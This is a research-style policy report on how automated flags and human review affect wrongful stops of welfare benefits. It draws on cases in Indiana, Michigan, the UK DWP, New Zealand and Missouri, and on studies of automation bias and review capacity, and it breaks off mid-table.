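States face another large software project because of a federal law passed in July 2025. The law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study, volunteer or take part in similar activities for at least 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. It mainly affects people aged 19 to 64 who qualify under the expansion of Medicaid to low-income adults. States must apply the requirement by 1 January 2027 and may start earlier. The federal government can give a state until the end of 2028 if the state is making a good-faith effort to comply.

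The law tells states to use reliable data such as payroll records, where possible, before asking people for documents. This is a better use of data matching than Michigan's. A payroll record showing 100 hours of work can keep someone covered without any effort on their part, and if the record is matched to the wrong person, the mistake does not end anyone's coverage.

The difficulty is with people the data don't clear. A missing payroll record doesn't prove that someone is idle, just as a missing return flight didn't prove that a British family had emigrated. A cleaner paid in cash may work 90 hours and appear in no database. Someone caring for a disabled relative may be exempt without the state having any record of it. States that treat these people as failing the requirement will repeat HMRC's mistake on a larger scale.

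If a state can't verify that someone meets the requirement, the law requires it to send a notice and give the person 30 days to show that they comply or are exempt. People who are already enrolled keep their coverage during that period. Before ending coverage, the state must consider whether they qualify for Medicaid in another way, and must give them written notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

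The duty to consider other ways of qualifying addresses one of the main faults in Tennessee, but the procedure still depends on people replying, and the law doesn't require a caseworker to try to reach those who don't. Thirty days is not long for someone who needs a letter from an employer or a doctor, and it helps little if the only way to get an answer is through a call centre as overloaded as those that have delayed food aid. States could reduce wrongful stops by searching medical claims for signs of an exempt condition and by telephoning people before the 30 days run out.

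### New York's law on human oversight

New York's legislature tried to address automation more directly in 2024 by passing the LOADinG Act. As passed, it barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance without continued and meaningful human review. It also required them to test their systems and publish assessments of the effects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024.

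Amendments in early 2025 appear to have removed much of that version's duty to review automated benefit decisions. They concentrated on disclosing automated tools used in employment decisions and on keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems. An inventory can help lawyers and journalists decide which systems to investigate, but it does not require a caseworker to review a flagged case before payments stop. For that protection, New Yorkers on welfare still depend mainly on the hearing right that DeJesus and the other plaintiffs won in 1970.

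## What a wrongful stop does to a household

In the previous section's invented example, notice and review were worth their cost if the average wrongful stop did more than $186 of harm, or $372 on less favourable assumptions. Real stops probably do more harm than that. Much of the harm is reversible, although critics of automated stops often describe it as irreversible and invisible. Some of it is irreversible, and agencies' records miss many of the households affected.

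### What back payment repairs

Suppose a mother of two earns $1,600 a month and spends all of it on rent of $1,000 and other bills of $600. A $500 benefit pays for food, and she has no savings. These figures are also invented. In March the benefit stops by mistake. She buys food with half of the rent money, and the landlord adds a $50 late fee. In April she again spends half of the rent money on food, then borrows $500 from a payday lender, at a charge of $75, to pay that month's rent in full. In May the agency admits its mistake, restarts the benefit and repays the missing $1,000. This clears the loan and the rent arrears, but she still owes $125 in fees and has no money left to pay them.

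The household would be worse off if the benefit were American food aid, which usually comes on a card that works only in food shops. The extra $1,000 would buy groceries but could not pay the landlord or the lender.

Some stops also come with a demand for repayment. In Michigan these demands reached $187,000, according to PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, which lists evictions, divorces, bankruptcies and suicide among the results. The list doesn't show how common each was, and much of the damage may have come from seized wages and tax refunds rather than the missed benefit.

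Losing health cover is harder to put right than losing cash, because many people go without treatment while they are uncovered. A state can backdate the cover, but that only pays for treatment they have already had. Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, lost her Medicaid when Indiana automated its welfare system, according to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*. She could not afford insulin for seven months, spent two days in intensive care, and told a public meeting that her kidneys and eyes were at risk. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services told the magazine that most people stop getting care while the state decides on their eligibility, and that "it's really hard to make somebody whole" afterwards.

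Some patients need treatment before an appeal can be decided. The Tennessee Justice Center's *A TennCare Administrative Error Denies a Young Father and Cancer Patient* describes a man who was diagnosed with a rare, aggressive cancer at 28 and denied a bone marrow transplant because of an error in the state's Medicaid programme. The centre campaigns on such cases, so its examples are not typical, but a delay of a few months can be dangerous for someone in his position.

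| Loss | What a later payment repairs |
|---|---|
| The benefit itself | All of it, if the agency repays the full amount |
| Late fees and interest | Nothing, unless the agency pays separate compensation |
| Rent arrears | The debt, but not a tenancy that has already ended |
| Skipped meals | Nothing, though the household can buy food again |
| Bills for treatment already received | All of them, if the agency backdates the cover |
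| Treatment the person went without | Nothing, if the illness has progressed |
| A job lost because childcare ended, as Dutch parents risked | The childcare money, but not the job |

### Indiana's automation and Omega Young

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM to process claims for food aid, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit for poor families with children. The ten-year contract was worth $1.3 billion, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2016). Governor Mitch Daniels had complained of fraud, high error rates and very poor service under the old system. Wu and Meyer (2023) note in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that the old system's error rates for food aid were slightly above the national average but below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

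The new software took applications online, stored scanned documents and queued each task for the next free worker, but it made no predictions. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, while the state still made the final decision on eligibility. Households that had dealt with one local caseworker now spoke to a different operator each time they called.

The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. People had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and many of the new copies were lost or left unread. The backlog grew from about 11,000 documents in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Staff often treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not identify what was missing. Operators who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denials just to make their work look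 more timely.

Omega Young, who had ovarian cancer, got a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid. She called to explain that she was in hospital and could not make the appointment, but the state cut off her benefits for "failure to cooperate". Virginia Eubanks recounts in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* that Young could no longer afford her medication or pay her rent. She also lost her food aid and her free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

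New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* describes her appeal as lasting a year, but the letter came in the autumn of 2008, so the stop can have lasted about six months at most. There is no evidence that the stop hastened her death. She lost medication, a secure home and a way to get to hospital during her last months, and the ruling could not give her those. The state had stopped her benefits for lack of a response, although she had responded. It is unclear why her benefits did not continue during the appeal, as American rules often allow. When Indiana later sued IBM over the failed system, its complaint included the case of a woman with terminal cancer who had lost her benefits in the same way.

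Eubanks counts a million denials in the first three years, roughly 350,000 (54%) more than in the three years before. A recession was pushing more people to apply, and some of the denials will have been correct, so these figures don't show how many decisions were wrongful.

For a better estimate, Wu and Meyer compared the 59 automated counties with 31 that kept their caseworkers, leaving out the state's two most populous counties. Food-aid enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years. Within a year, enrolment in the automated counties fell relative to the others by 15% for food aid, 24% for TANF and 4% for Medicaid, according to records covering nearly 3 million recipients. TANF families had to renew every six months, more often than most people on the other two programmes, so they had more chances to fail a renewal.

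Some of the people missing from the rolls may have been ineligible, and others never got through the application. At renewal, though, the recipients who lost benefits under the automated system tended to be needier, with lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. A check that worked properly would mostly remove people whose incomes had risen. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

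The state ended the contract in December 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help from local caseworkers. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the denial notices had explained too little, but it allowed the state to refuse food aid to applicants who failed to cooperate. That ruling came three years after Young's death. A trial court also ordered IBM to pay $128 million in damages, less about $50 million in fees the state owed the company, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2019). The damages went to the state as IBM's customer, not to the households.

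### Studies of people who lost benefits

Young's case shows how severe the harm can be, but not how common it is. Comparing people who lose a benefit with people who keep it can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Researchers therefore look for rules or dates that affect who loses a benefit but are unrelated to how well people are doing.

Recipients of American food aid have to renew their claims through an interview, and some get a date late in the process, which leaves less time to reschedule if they miss it. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, found that later dates reduced successful renewals by 22%. The additional households that failed to renew would have succeeded with an earlier date, so they were almost certainly still entitled to aid. They were also as needy as the average participant.

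An earlier version of Homonoff and Somerville's paper estimates that these households lost an average of $600 in food aid over the following year. This study is the closest to a wrongful stop because the households still qualified. Even before counting late fees or skipped meals, the loss is well above the thresholds of $186 and $372, though it is below the $1,410 threshold that applied when a second database had already removed most of the wrong flags. The comparison is rough because the thresholds came from invented figures, but it suggests that notice and review are easiest to justify where many of the flags are wrong.

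The longest follow-up is of people whom officials correctly removed from a benefit. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American benefit for elderly or disabled people with low incomes. Children and adults have to meet different medical tests, and the adult test is based on ability to work. A law passed in August 1996 required officials to apply the adult test to children on SSI when they turned 18. Officials reviewed nearly all recipients who turned 18 after the law passed and almost none who had turned 18 before.

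In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith compared young people on either side of that date, a method called regression discontinuity. People born a few weeks apart should have had much the same prospects apart from the review. The samples ranged from 21,768 people for criminal charges to 28,843 for employment. Removal cost each person nearly $10,000 a year.

Over the next two decades, removal raised the average number of criminal charges from 2.04 to 2.50, though the 95% confidence interval for this increase just includes zero. The evidence is much firmer for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and prostitution, where charges rose by 60%. The chance of spending time in prison in a given year rose from 4.7% to 7.6%. The researchers found no similar jump at the same date in 1994, 1995 or 1997.

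Removal from benefits also led some people to work. The share earning at least $15,000 a year rose by 4.4 percentage points, but the share charged with a money-making crime rose by 9.3 points. Over two decades, the government gained about $49,000 per person from lower spending and extra tax, but spent about $41,000 more on police, courts and prisons.

These young people had failed the adult medical test, so the study measures the effect of losing income, not of an official mistake. They also lost far more than a month or two of payments. The study still offers some evidence about whether the harm can be reversed. By 2007 to 2012, many people in the comparison group had also left SSI, and the gap between the groups in SSI receipt had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14, but the gap in money-making crime had grown. Losing the income at 18 apparently did damage that losing it later did not,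 perhaps because an early conviction makes it harder to find a job. It is unknown whether prompt repayment would have prevented this.

Losing health cover can be fatal. Each year, nearly a million Americans with both Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, lose Medicaid and later lose a subsidy that makes their prescriptions cheaper. *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025), by Eric Roberts and colleagues, compared people who lost the subsidy at different times. People who lost Medicaid between January and June kept the subsidy until the end of that year, while those who lost Medicaid between July and December kept the subsidy for another year. The first group had 969,606 members, according to HealthDay's *Mortality Up With Loss of Low Income Subsidy for Drugs* (2025).

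Penn Today reports that losing Medicare's low-income drug subsidy raised the death rate by 4%, or nearly 3,000 additional deaths in 11 months. For people with HIV, the rise was 22%, according to MedPath's *Medicare Low-Income Drug Subsidy Loss Linked to Higher Mortality Rates*. Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* (2025) describes a separate study by Wyse and Meyer, which found that Medicaid also saves the lives of younger adults.

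The Medicare study combines people who no longer qualified for Medicaid with people who lost it over paperwork. More than half regained it within a year, which suggests that paperwork was a common reason, though some may have qualified again because their incomes fell. The distinction matters less for this outcome than for crime, because a patient who can't afford heart medication is in danger whether or not the state was right to end coverage.

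Roberts, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) projected in *Loss of subsidized drug coverage and mortality following Medicaid disenrollment* that 18,200 more people would die each year if 1.38 million of these people lost Medicaid. This is about one death for every 76 people, roughly four times the rate implied by the study's main figures. The projection must therefore depend on further assumptions, so the 4% estimate is firmer.

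### Why official counts miss wrongful stops

Agencies often cite a lack of appeals or complaints in their defence, as HMRC and India's central government did.

Suppose that an agency stops 10,000 payments and that 2,000 of the stops, or 20%, are wrongful. Of the wrongly stopped households, 15% appeal, which makes 300 appeals. Another 200 come from households that the agency was right to stop. Judges uphold 270 appeals from the first group and, by mistake, 10 from the second. The success rate is

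280 / 500 = 56%

but the share of all stops that judges overturn is

280 / 10,000 = 2.8%

Critics can quote the first figure and the agency the second, but neither is close to the true error rate of 20%. The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* had a similar argument.

Very different error rates can produce the same 300 appeals from households whose benefits were wrongly stopped, so studying those appeals more carefully would not establish the error rate.

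| Wrongful stops out of 10,000 | Share of those households that appeal | Appeals from those households |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 60% | 300 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 15% | 300 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 6% | 300 |

Only a random sample of the stopped households would show which row is correct, and the recheck of Indian ration cards did not use one.

People often have to be unusually persistent to get a benefit back. Indiana Public Media (2026) reports on a five-year-old boy with cerebral palsy whose Medicaid helps pay for nursing at home. Indiana interrupted his coverage and restored it in mid-July, after his family had repeatedly contacted the agency and asked state lawmakers for help. A parent who is ill or has several jobs may give up after the second call, and the stop will then appear in the records as undisputed.

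No-response stops are even harder to detect, because an agency can count them as savings. If it ends 1,000 monthly payments of $200 because the recipients didn't answer a letter, it can report saving $200,000 a month. If 300 of those households were still entitled, the agency owes them $60,000 of that. A more confusing letter would get fewer answers and increase the reported saving.

Basic figures may also be missing, as they were for the average length of the British suspensions and the number of Australians who were still eligible.

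Households that return soon after a stop provide some indirect evidence of wrongful stops. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a given year, 17% to 28% of households on food aid in selected American states left and came back within four months. Common reasons for missing a renewal included letters sent to the wrong address, unclear instructions, trouble with documents and agency delays. Many of these families presumably qualified throughout, although some will have briefly earned too much. The estimate leaves out entitled families that never returned, who may have lost the most.

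Deaths are especially hard to trace to a stop. Nobody can identify which patients would have lived if they had kept their drug subsidy. Researchers could detect the 4% increase only by comparing very large groups of people, and a single benefits office would have seen nothing unusual.

### The objection that most stops are brief

For many households, a wrongful stop is short and ends in full repayment, as officials can point out. HMRC resolved most of its eligible cases within a few months and backdated the payments. Most of the food-aid households in Homonoff and Somerville's study re-enrolled quickly. Someone with savings may lose little more than an afternoon on the phone. An agency that treated every wrongful stop as a catastrophe could run almost no checks.

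The losses are very uneven. A quarter of the households in the food-aid study were still without the benefit more than a year later. If they accounted for nearly all of the $600 average loss, each lost about $2,400, and an official who looked only at the typical household would miss most of the harm.

Full repayment is also less common than people who raise this objection assume. The $600 is food aid that families were entitled to but never received. In Australia, compensation came years after many of the cancellations.

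Even a short stop can do lasting damage if it comes at the wrong time. Rent is due on a fixed day, and someone with diabetes may need insulin every day. A data match doesn't show which household has savings and which has a child who depends on a nurse. An agency can ask before it stops the payment, but the answer has to reach someone who can act on it. Omega Young's benefits stopped even though she had told the call centre that she was in hospital.

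## Whether human reviewers catch wrong flags

A household's explanation helps only if the official who receives it is able and willing to overrule the flag. In several systems in use, officials clear large numbers of flagged claims. It is much harder to establish how many wrong flags they miss, because agencies seldom recheck reviewers' decisions.

### Housing Benefit reviews in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to select high-risk claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Staff then review those claims. In the pilot, two in three of the high-risk cases had the wrong payment. After three years of wider use, only one in three did, according to department data in Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The campaign group counts about 200,000 people whose correct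 payments were reviewed, and says these checks cost the public £4.4 million, or about £22 each.

HMRC's Child Benefit match also did worse after its pilot. If an agency plans its staffing based on pilot results, its reviewers may spend most of their time on people who have done nothing wrong.

Some of the wrong Housing Benefit payments will only have needed correcting, so fewer than one in three flagged households should have lost the benefit altogether.

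The figure is more encouraging about the reviewers, who disagreed with the software twice as often as they agreed with it. But it doesn't show that they cleared every wrong flag. Suppose officials review 900 flags, clear 600, and never clear a claim that is actually incorrect. That result could come from reviewers who caught every wrong flag or from reviewers who missed many.

| Wrong flags among the 900 | Wrong flags cleared | Wrong flags missed | Share of the 300 adverse decisions that are mistaken |
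|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 700 | 600 | 100 | 33% |
| 800 | 600 | 200 | 67% |

As with appeals, the only way to find out which row is right would be for someone to investigate a random sample of decisions afresh, without knowing what the first official decided.

### The trial for Universal Credit reviews

The department is now testing machine learning in its much larger Targeted Case Review of Universal Credit. Stevens, in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, traces the programme to an earlier exercise that rechecked 900,000 awards made while the department relaxed its checks during the pandemic. According to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, the programme employed around 6,000 reviewers by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims.

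IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions confirmed in 2026 that it was testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review. So far the review programme has selected claims at random or by simple rules, and the department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the model would help staff decide which cases to review first, and that the department would consider alternatives if it performed badly. The department promises that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case.

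The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, close to the 20% that the National Audit Office reported for 2024-25. At 21%, the department has to review about 476,000 claims to find 100,000 errors, and 376,000 of those claims are correct. If a model raised the rate to 40%, staff would need only 250,000 reviews, 150,000 of them of correct claims. Better selection could spare more than 200,000 people a review, which is a good reason to run the trial.

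Whether the model achieves this is a separate question from who makes the decision. The department would have to compare the model's selections with a random sample, counting errors the same way in both, and look at who gets selected. The Lab said earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) finds "minimal concerns" of discrimination in the model that scores requests for advances, but the department plans to retrain it.

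Reviews burden people even when their claims are correct. If someone spends three hours finding documents and talking to the agent, that time is worth £36 at £12 an hour, roughly the minimum wage. The department's estimated savings to March 2025 average about £505 per review, although this includes future overpayments that it expects to have prevented. On these figures, the lost time alone is a weak argument against the reviews. The stress and the risk of losing the payment over a missed deadline matter more.

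There is little research on what people experience when they go through a review. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through one. Based on these interviews, they question whether the department can keep the process fair as it expands to millions of claimants. The interviews can show how a review goes wrong, but 22 are too few to estimate how often that happens.

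The department's record on requests for advances is also incomplete. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk, which saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. This figure counts only the cases where officials agreed with the model, so judging their review would also require knowing how often they disagreed and whether they were right.

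In July 2025 an MP asked whether the department collects data on false positives from its fraud detection tools. The minister answered that the department processes data with "meaningful human input" and referred to its fairness assessment (Western, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*). Human input may reduce wrong decisions, but the department would need data on false positives to know by how much.

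The department used to pause Universal Credit claims while officials looked into the algorithm's flags. A senior official told MPs that it had stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. If payments continue during the review, a slow review no longer leaves a family without money. It is unclear whether the change covers requests for advances, where the department had measured a median pause of one day.

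### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias might see a flag for undeclared income, read a payslip that explains it, and stop the payment anyway. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research on this bias. They found it in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

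Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. A reviewer might accept a fraud flag more readily when the claimant has a foreign name.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's, and whether they are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype. Participants decided which teacher's contract a hypothetical school should not renew, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, both in a first experiment with 605 members of the public and in a second with 904 people. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the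 algorithm or the expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated the Dutch news, had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

These results offer only limited reassurance. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a person, so participants could have deferred too much to both and still shown no automation bias. Each participant also made only one decision, in a survey, whereas a benefits official may handle thousands of flags and have a target to meet. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims also worked under different conditions, because nobody told them why the model had selected a claim.

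An agency that publishes only its overall clearance rate can also miss selective adherence. Suppose that software wrongly flags 500 claimants with Dutch names and 500 with foreign names. If reviewers clear 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, they clear 70% overall. But 100 people with Dutch names and 200 with foreign names wrongly lose their payments, even though the software wrongly flagged the same number in each group.

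Vaccaro and colleagues' *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together on tasks where the people outperformed the AI on their own.

### The child-protection trial

The best evidence from officials doing their real jobs comes from American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. For each report, the team has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family, and it sends one in about 30% of cases.

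In a trial with a sample of 4,681, researchers randomly chose the families for which a team could consult an algorithm. The algorithm used past child-welfare records that the teams could already see to give a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. Teams did not have to consult or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

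Grimon and Mills then found in hospital records that children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families. The teams also investigated Black children with low scores less often, without a detectable increase in harm. That result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

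The teams' written notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, and it did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have done, and concluded that social workers using the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the finding on injuries, which comes directly from random assignment.

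The trial shows that officials can use an algorithm well without deferring to it, but it provides little evidence of how many wrong benefit flags they would catch, because reviewing those flags is a different task. The social workers discussed every reported family in a group and had no default decision to overturn, whereas a benefits reviewer usually works alone and sees only claims that the software has already marked as suspicious. The social workers were also deciding where to send help and scrutiny, while a benefits reviewer decides whether a household keeps its income.

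The study's method would transfer more easily. It measured success by hospital admissions, which did not depend on the social workers' own opinions. A benefits agency could get a similar measure by randomly assigning flagged claims to different review procedures and having a separate team investigate a sample from each.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, studied 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge algorithmic advice and often accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

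Green argues that rules requiring human review also cause harm. An agency can point to the human reviewer as proof that its software is safe, and so introduce a system it could not otherwise defend. If something goes wrong, it can blame the frontline worker instead of the managers and suppliers who chose the software. Green would require agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that their form of oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

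In both the UK and Australia, involving a person made the procedure look safer than it was. HMRC told auditors that its staff made every suspension themselves, but those staff had no payroll evidence they could use to question the travel match. Australian officials spoke to job seekers before a cancellation but never made the decision the law required.

Many experiments on oversight ask people to predict something more accurately than an algorithm, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, with little information that the algorithm lacks. Benefit reviewers, however, can often find out whether a flag is right. They can ask a mother whether she boarded a flight and look at her boarding pass or hospital letter. They need to be able to contact the household to do this, which is a reason to give reviewers time and evidence rather than just put a person at the end of the process.

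Another reply is that imperfect reviewers can still prevent much harm. In the invented example at the start of this report, the software wrongly flagged 29,400 entitled households. If reviewers caught only half of those errors, 14,700 of these households would keep their payments.

Green could answer that the agency might never have introduced such inaccurate software without being able to promise human review. The disagreement depends on what agencies would do without an oversight rule. Some might drop the software, but Michigan ran its unemployment system for almost two years with no one reviewing its fraud findings. An agency that expects to save money may use the software with or without a rule, and in that case having a weak reviewer is better than having none.

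Green's argument is strongest against laws that require only human review. His proposal is compatible with review before a payment stops, as long as the agency tests the reviewers as well as the software.

### AI flags for errors in American food aid

A new simulation illustrates how much can depend on an untested assumption about reviewers. A 2025 law will require American states to pay part of the cost of food aid from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

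In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) compared ways for states to find mistakes before they pay. A caseworker makes a provisional decision, and a second, experienced official checks selected cases and returns any errors for correction. The state can select cases by using a risk score, by using a language model to find specific discrepancies in the documents, or by combining the two.

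The simulation used real records of errors but imaginary AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. He also assumed that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they reviewed, at five minutes per flag. The last 80% is an assumption about human performance, and nobody measured it. Together, the assumptions imply that the state would correct

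0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

of the visible errors if staff checked every flag.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, but typically at about seven times the cost. These costs cover reviewers' time but not AI development. Chohlas-Wood also varied the assumption about reviewers while keeping the other assumptions fixed.

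| Real errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with AI flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The combined method therefore still looks useful even if reviewers fix real errors considerably less often than he assumed. But the simulation also assumes that reviewers never act on a false flag by mistake, so the only harm from a false flag is five minutes of lost staff time.

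Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation does not measure wrongful denials, the error that matters most to an entitled household. If reviewers received 1,000 flags, 200 of them false, and accepted 20% of the false ones, they would make 40 correct cases incorrect. If only a third of the flags were right, as in the British Housing Benefit reviews, the same error rate would make about 133 correct cases incorrect. Chohlas-Wood also warns that checks before payment could delay benefits or lead to burdensome requests for documents.

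The official error rate has a similar gap. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimates it from the states' reviews of a random sample of households receiving food aid, so the sample excludes households the state has wrongly cut off. Under this measure, a state under pressure to reach 6% would pay a penalty for overpaying a family but not for wrongly ending its benefit.

### How many minutes each case gets

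Five minutes per flag is a plausible assumption if the reviewer only has to compare a payslip with a number on a screen. In one state, experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check a household's income, and expected to need about seven and a half minutes if they checked more of the case. Finding out why two records disagree takes longer, especially if the official has to call the household.

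Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for cases after meetings and breaks. An agency has to review the 45,400 flags from the earlier example within 20 working days to finish before a month's notice runs out.

| Cases per reviewer per day | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 2,270 |
| 6 | 60 | 379 |
| 12 | 30 | 190 |
| 36 | 10 | 64 |
| 72 | 5 | 32 |

Targeted Case Review works at roughly the pace in the first row. An agency could move to the pace in the last row and still truthfully say that an official had examined every case. In five minutes, the official could read the flag and perhaps one document, while thirty minutes might allow a phone call if the claimant answered.

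The rule for unread cases can matter more than the reviewers' skill. Suppose the agency allows 30 minutes per case but hires only 150 reviewers. They finish 36,000 cases in the month and leave 9,400 unread. If flags are equally accurate throughout the pile, about 6,100 of the unread cases belong to entitled households. If payments stop automatically at the deadline, those households lose their money without anyone reviewing their cases. If payments continue until an official confirms the flag, the agency overpays about 3,300 ineligible households for a little longer.

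### Unread answers in New Zealand and unanswered calls in Missouri

In 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development mistakenly suspended the benefits of some people who had already replied to its requests to confirm their circumstances, the Otago Daily Times reported. A new law required people on several benefits to give this confirmation at least once every 52 weeks, and the ministry used automated systems to notify them. The ministry expected most people to reply online, but many sent paper forms, and staff fell behind.

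The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had told Parliament he was confident this had not happened. He had also defended automated decisions as a way to free staff for people with more complex needs. That aim is reasonable, but in this case the automated notices produced more paperwork than staff could handle. The ministry apologised and repaid the money. It could not say how many people it had affected or for how long, because the information was in individual files.

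In Missouri, the call centre was short of staff. People applying for food aid had to complete an interview, most of them by telephone, and many could not get through. Callers gave up on about a third of the calls that reached the interview queue, and one plaintiff in *Holmes v. Knodell* called ten times in three days. Nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. The federal judge in the case ruled that Missouri had broken food-aid law and denied applicants due process.

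Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, believe the Missouri ruling was the first to find that a call centre violated due process. No single faulty rule caused the denials, so the state could not fix them by deleting a line of code, as Michigan could with its warrant match. Missouri had 200 to 300 staff for all its calls, but had estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes.

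Daw and colleagues built a mathematical model of the queue. People who need food call again after hanging up. Their repeat calls make the queue longer, so more people hang up and call back. The standard model for call centres assumes that people who hang up never call back, so in that model, hang-ups reduce the load on an overloaded centre. According to Daw and colleagues, an agency that plans with the standard model will hire too few staff.

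Their model also counts people who have to return for another interview when their benefits come up for renewal. In a permanently overloaded centre, it implies roughly that

households lost per week = new households − (interviews completed ÷ interviews each household needs)

Suppose 1,000 new households call a food aid call centre each week, and its 50 agents each complete 30 successful interviews a week. If each household needs three interviews, one to join and two to renew, the centre can serve only 500 new households a week. The other 500, many of them entitled to food aid, eventually give up, some when they first apply and some at renewal.

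Hiring another 50 agents would solve the problem in this example. If the state instead halved the number of renewals, each household would need two interviews, and the same 50 agents could serve 750 households, reducing the number lost to 250. An agency can therefore protect entitled households by asking for fewer confirmations, although some people who no longer qualify will keep their benefits longer.

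The number of flags in Britain is about to rise sharply. In October 2026 the DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to identify benefit recipients who may have too much in savings or may have stayed abroad too long. According to the DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, a flag from a bank does not indicate wrongdoing and only prompts further enquiries. The government also plans to place 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in Jobcentres. If they all reviewed flags full-time for 220 days a year, they could examine 440,000 cases at one a day each, or 5.28 million at 12 a day each, spending half an hour per case.

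## What the cases share and a procedure for stopping payments

More flags do not necessarily lead to more wrongful stops, because much depends on what the agency does between the flag and the stop. The five countries handled this step very differently. In the table, the British column covers the first full rollout of the travel match, the Australian column covers the 985 cancellations for persistent failures, and the United States column covers Michigan's unemployment system.

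| | United Kingdom | Australia | Telangana | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Data match | Rule engine | Data match using machine learning, then fixed rules | Machine-learning risk score | Data match and rule engine |
| Corroboration before the stop | Basic exclusions only | An officer investigated the reported failure | None documented | An official reviewed the file | None |
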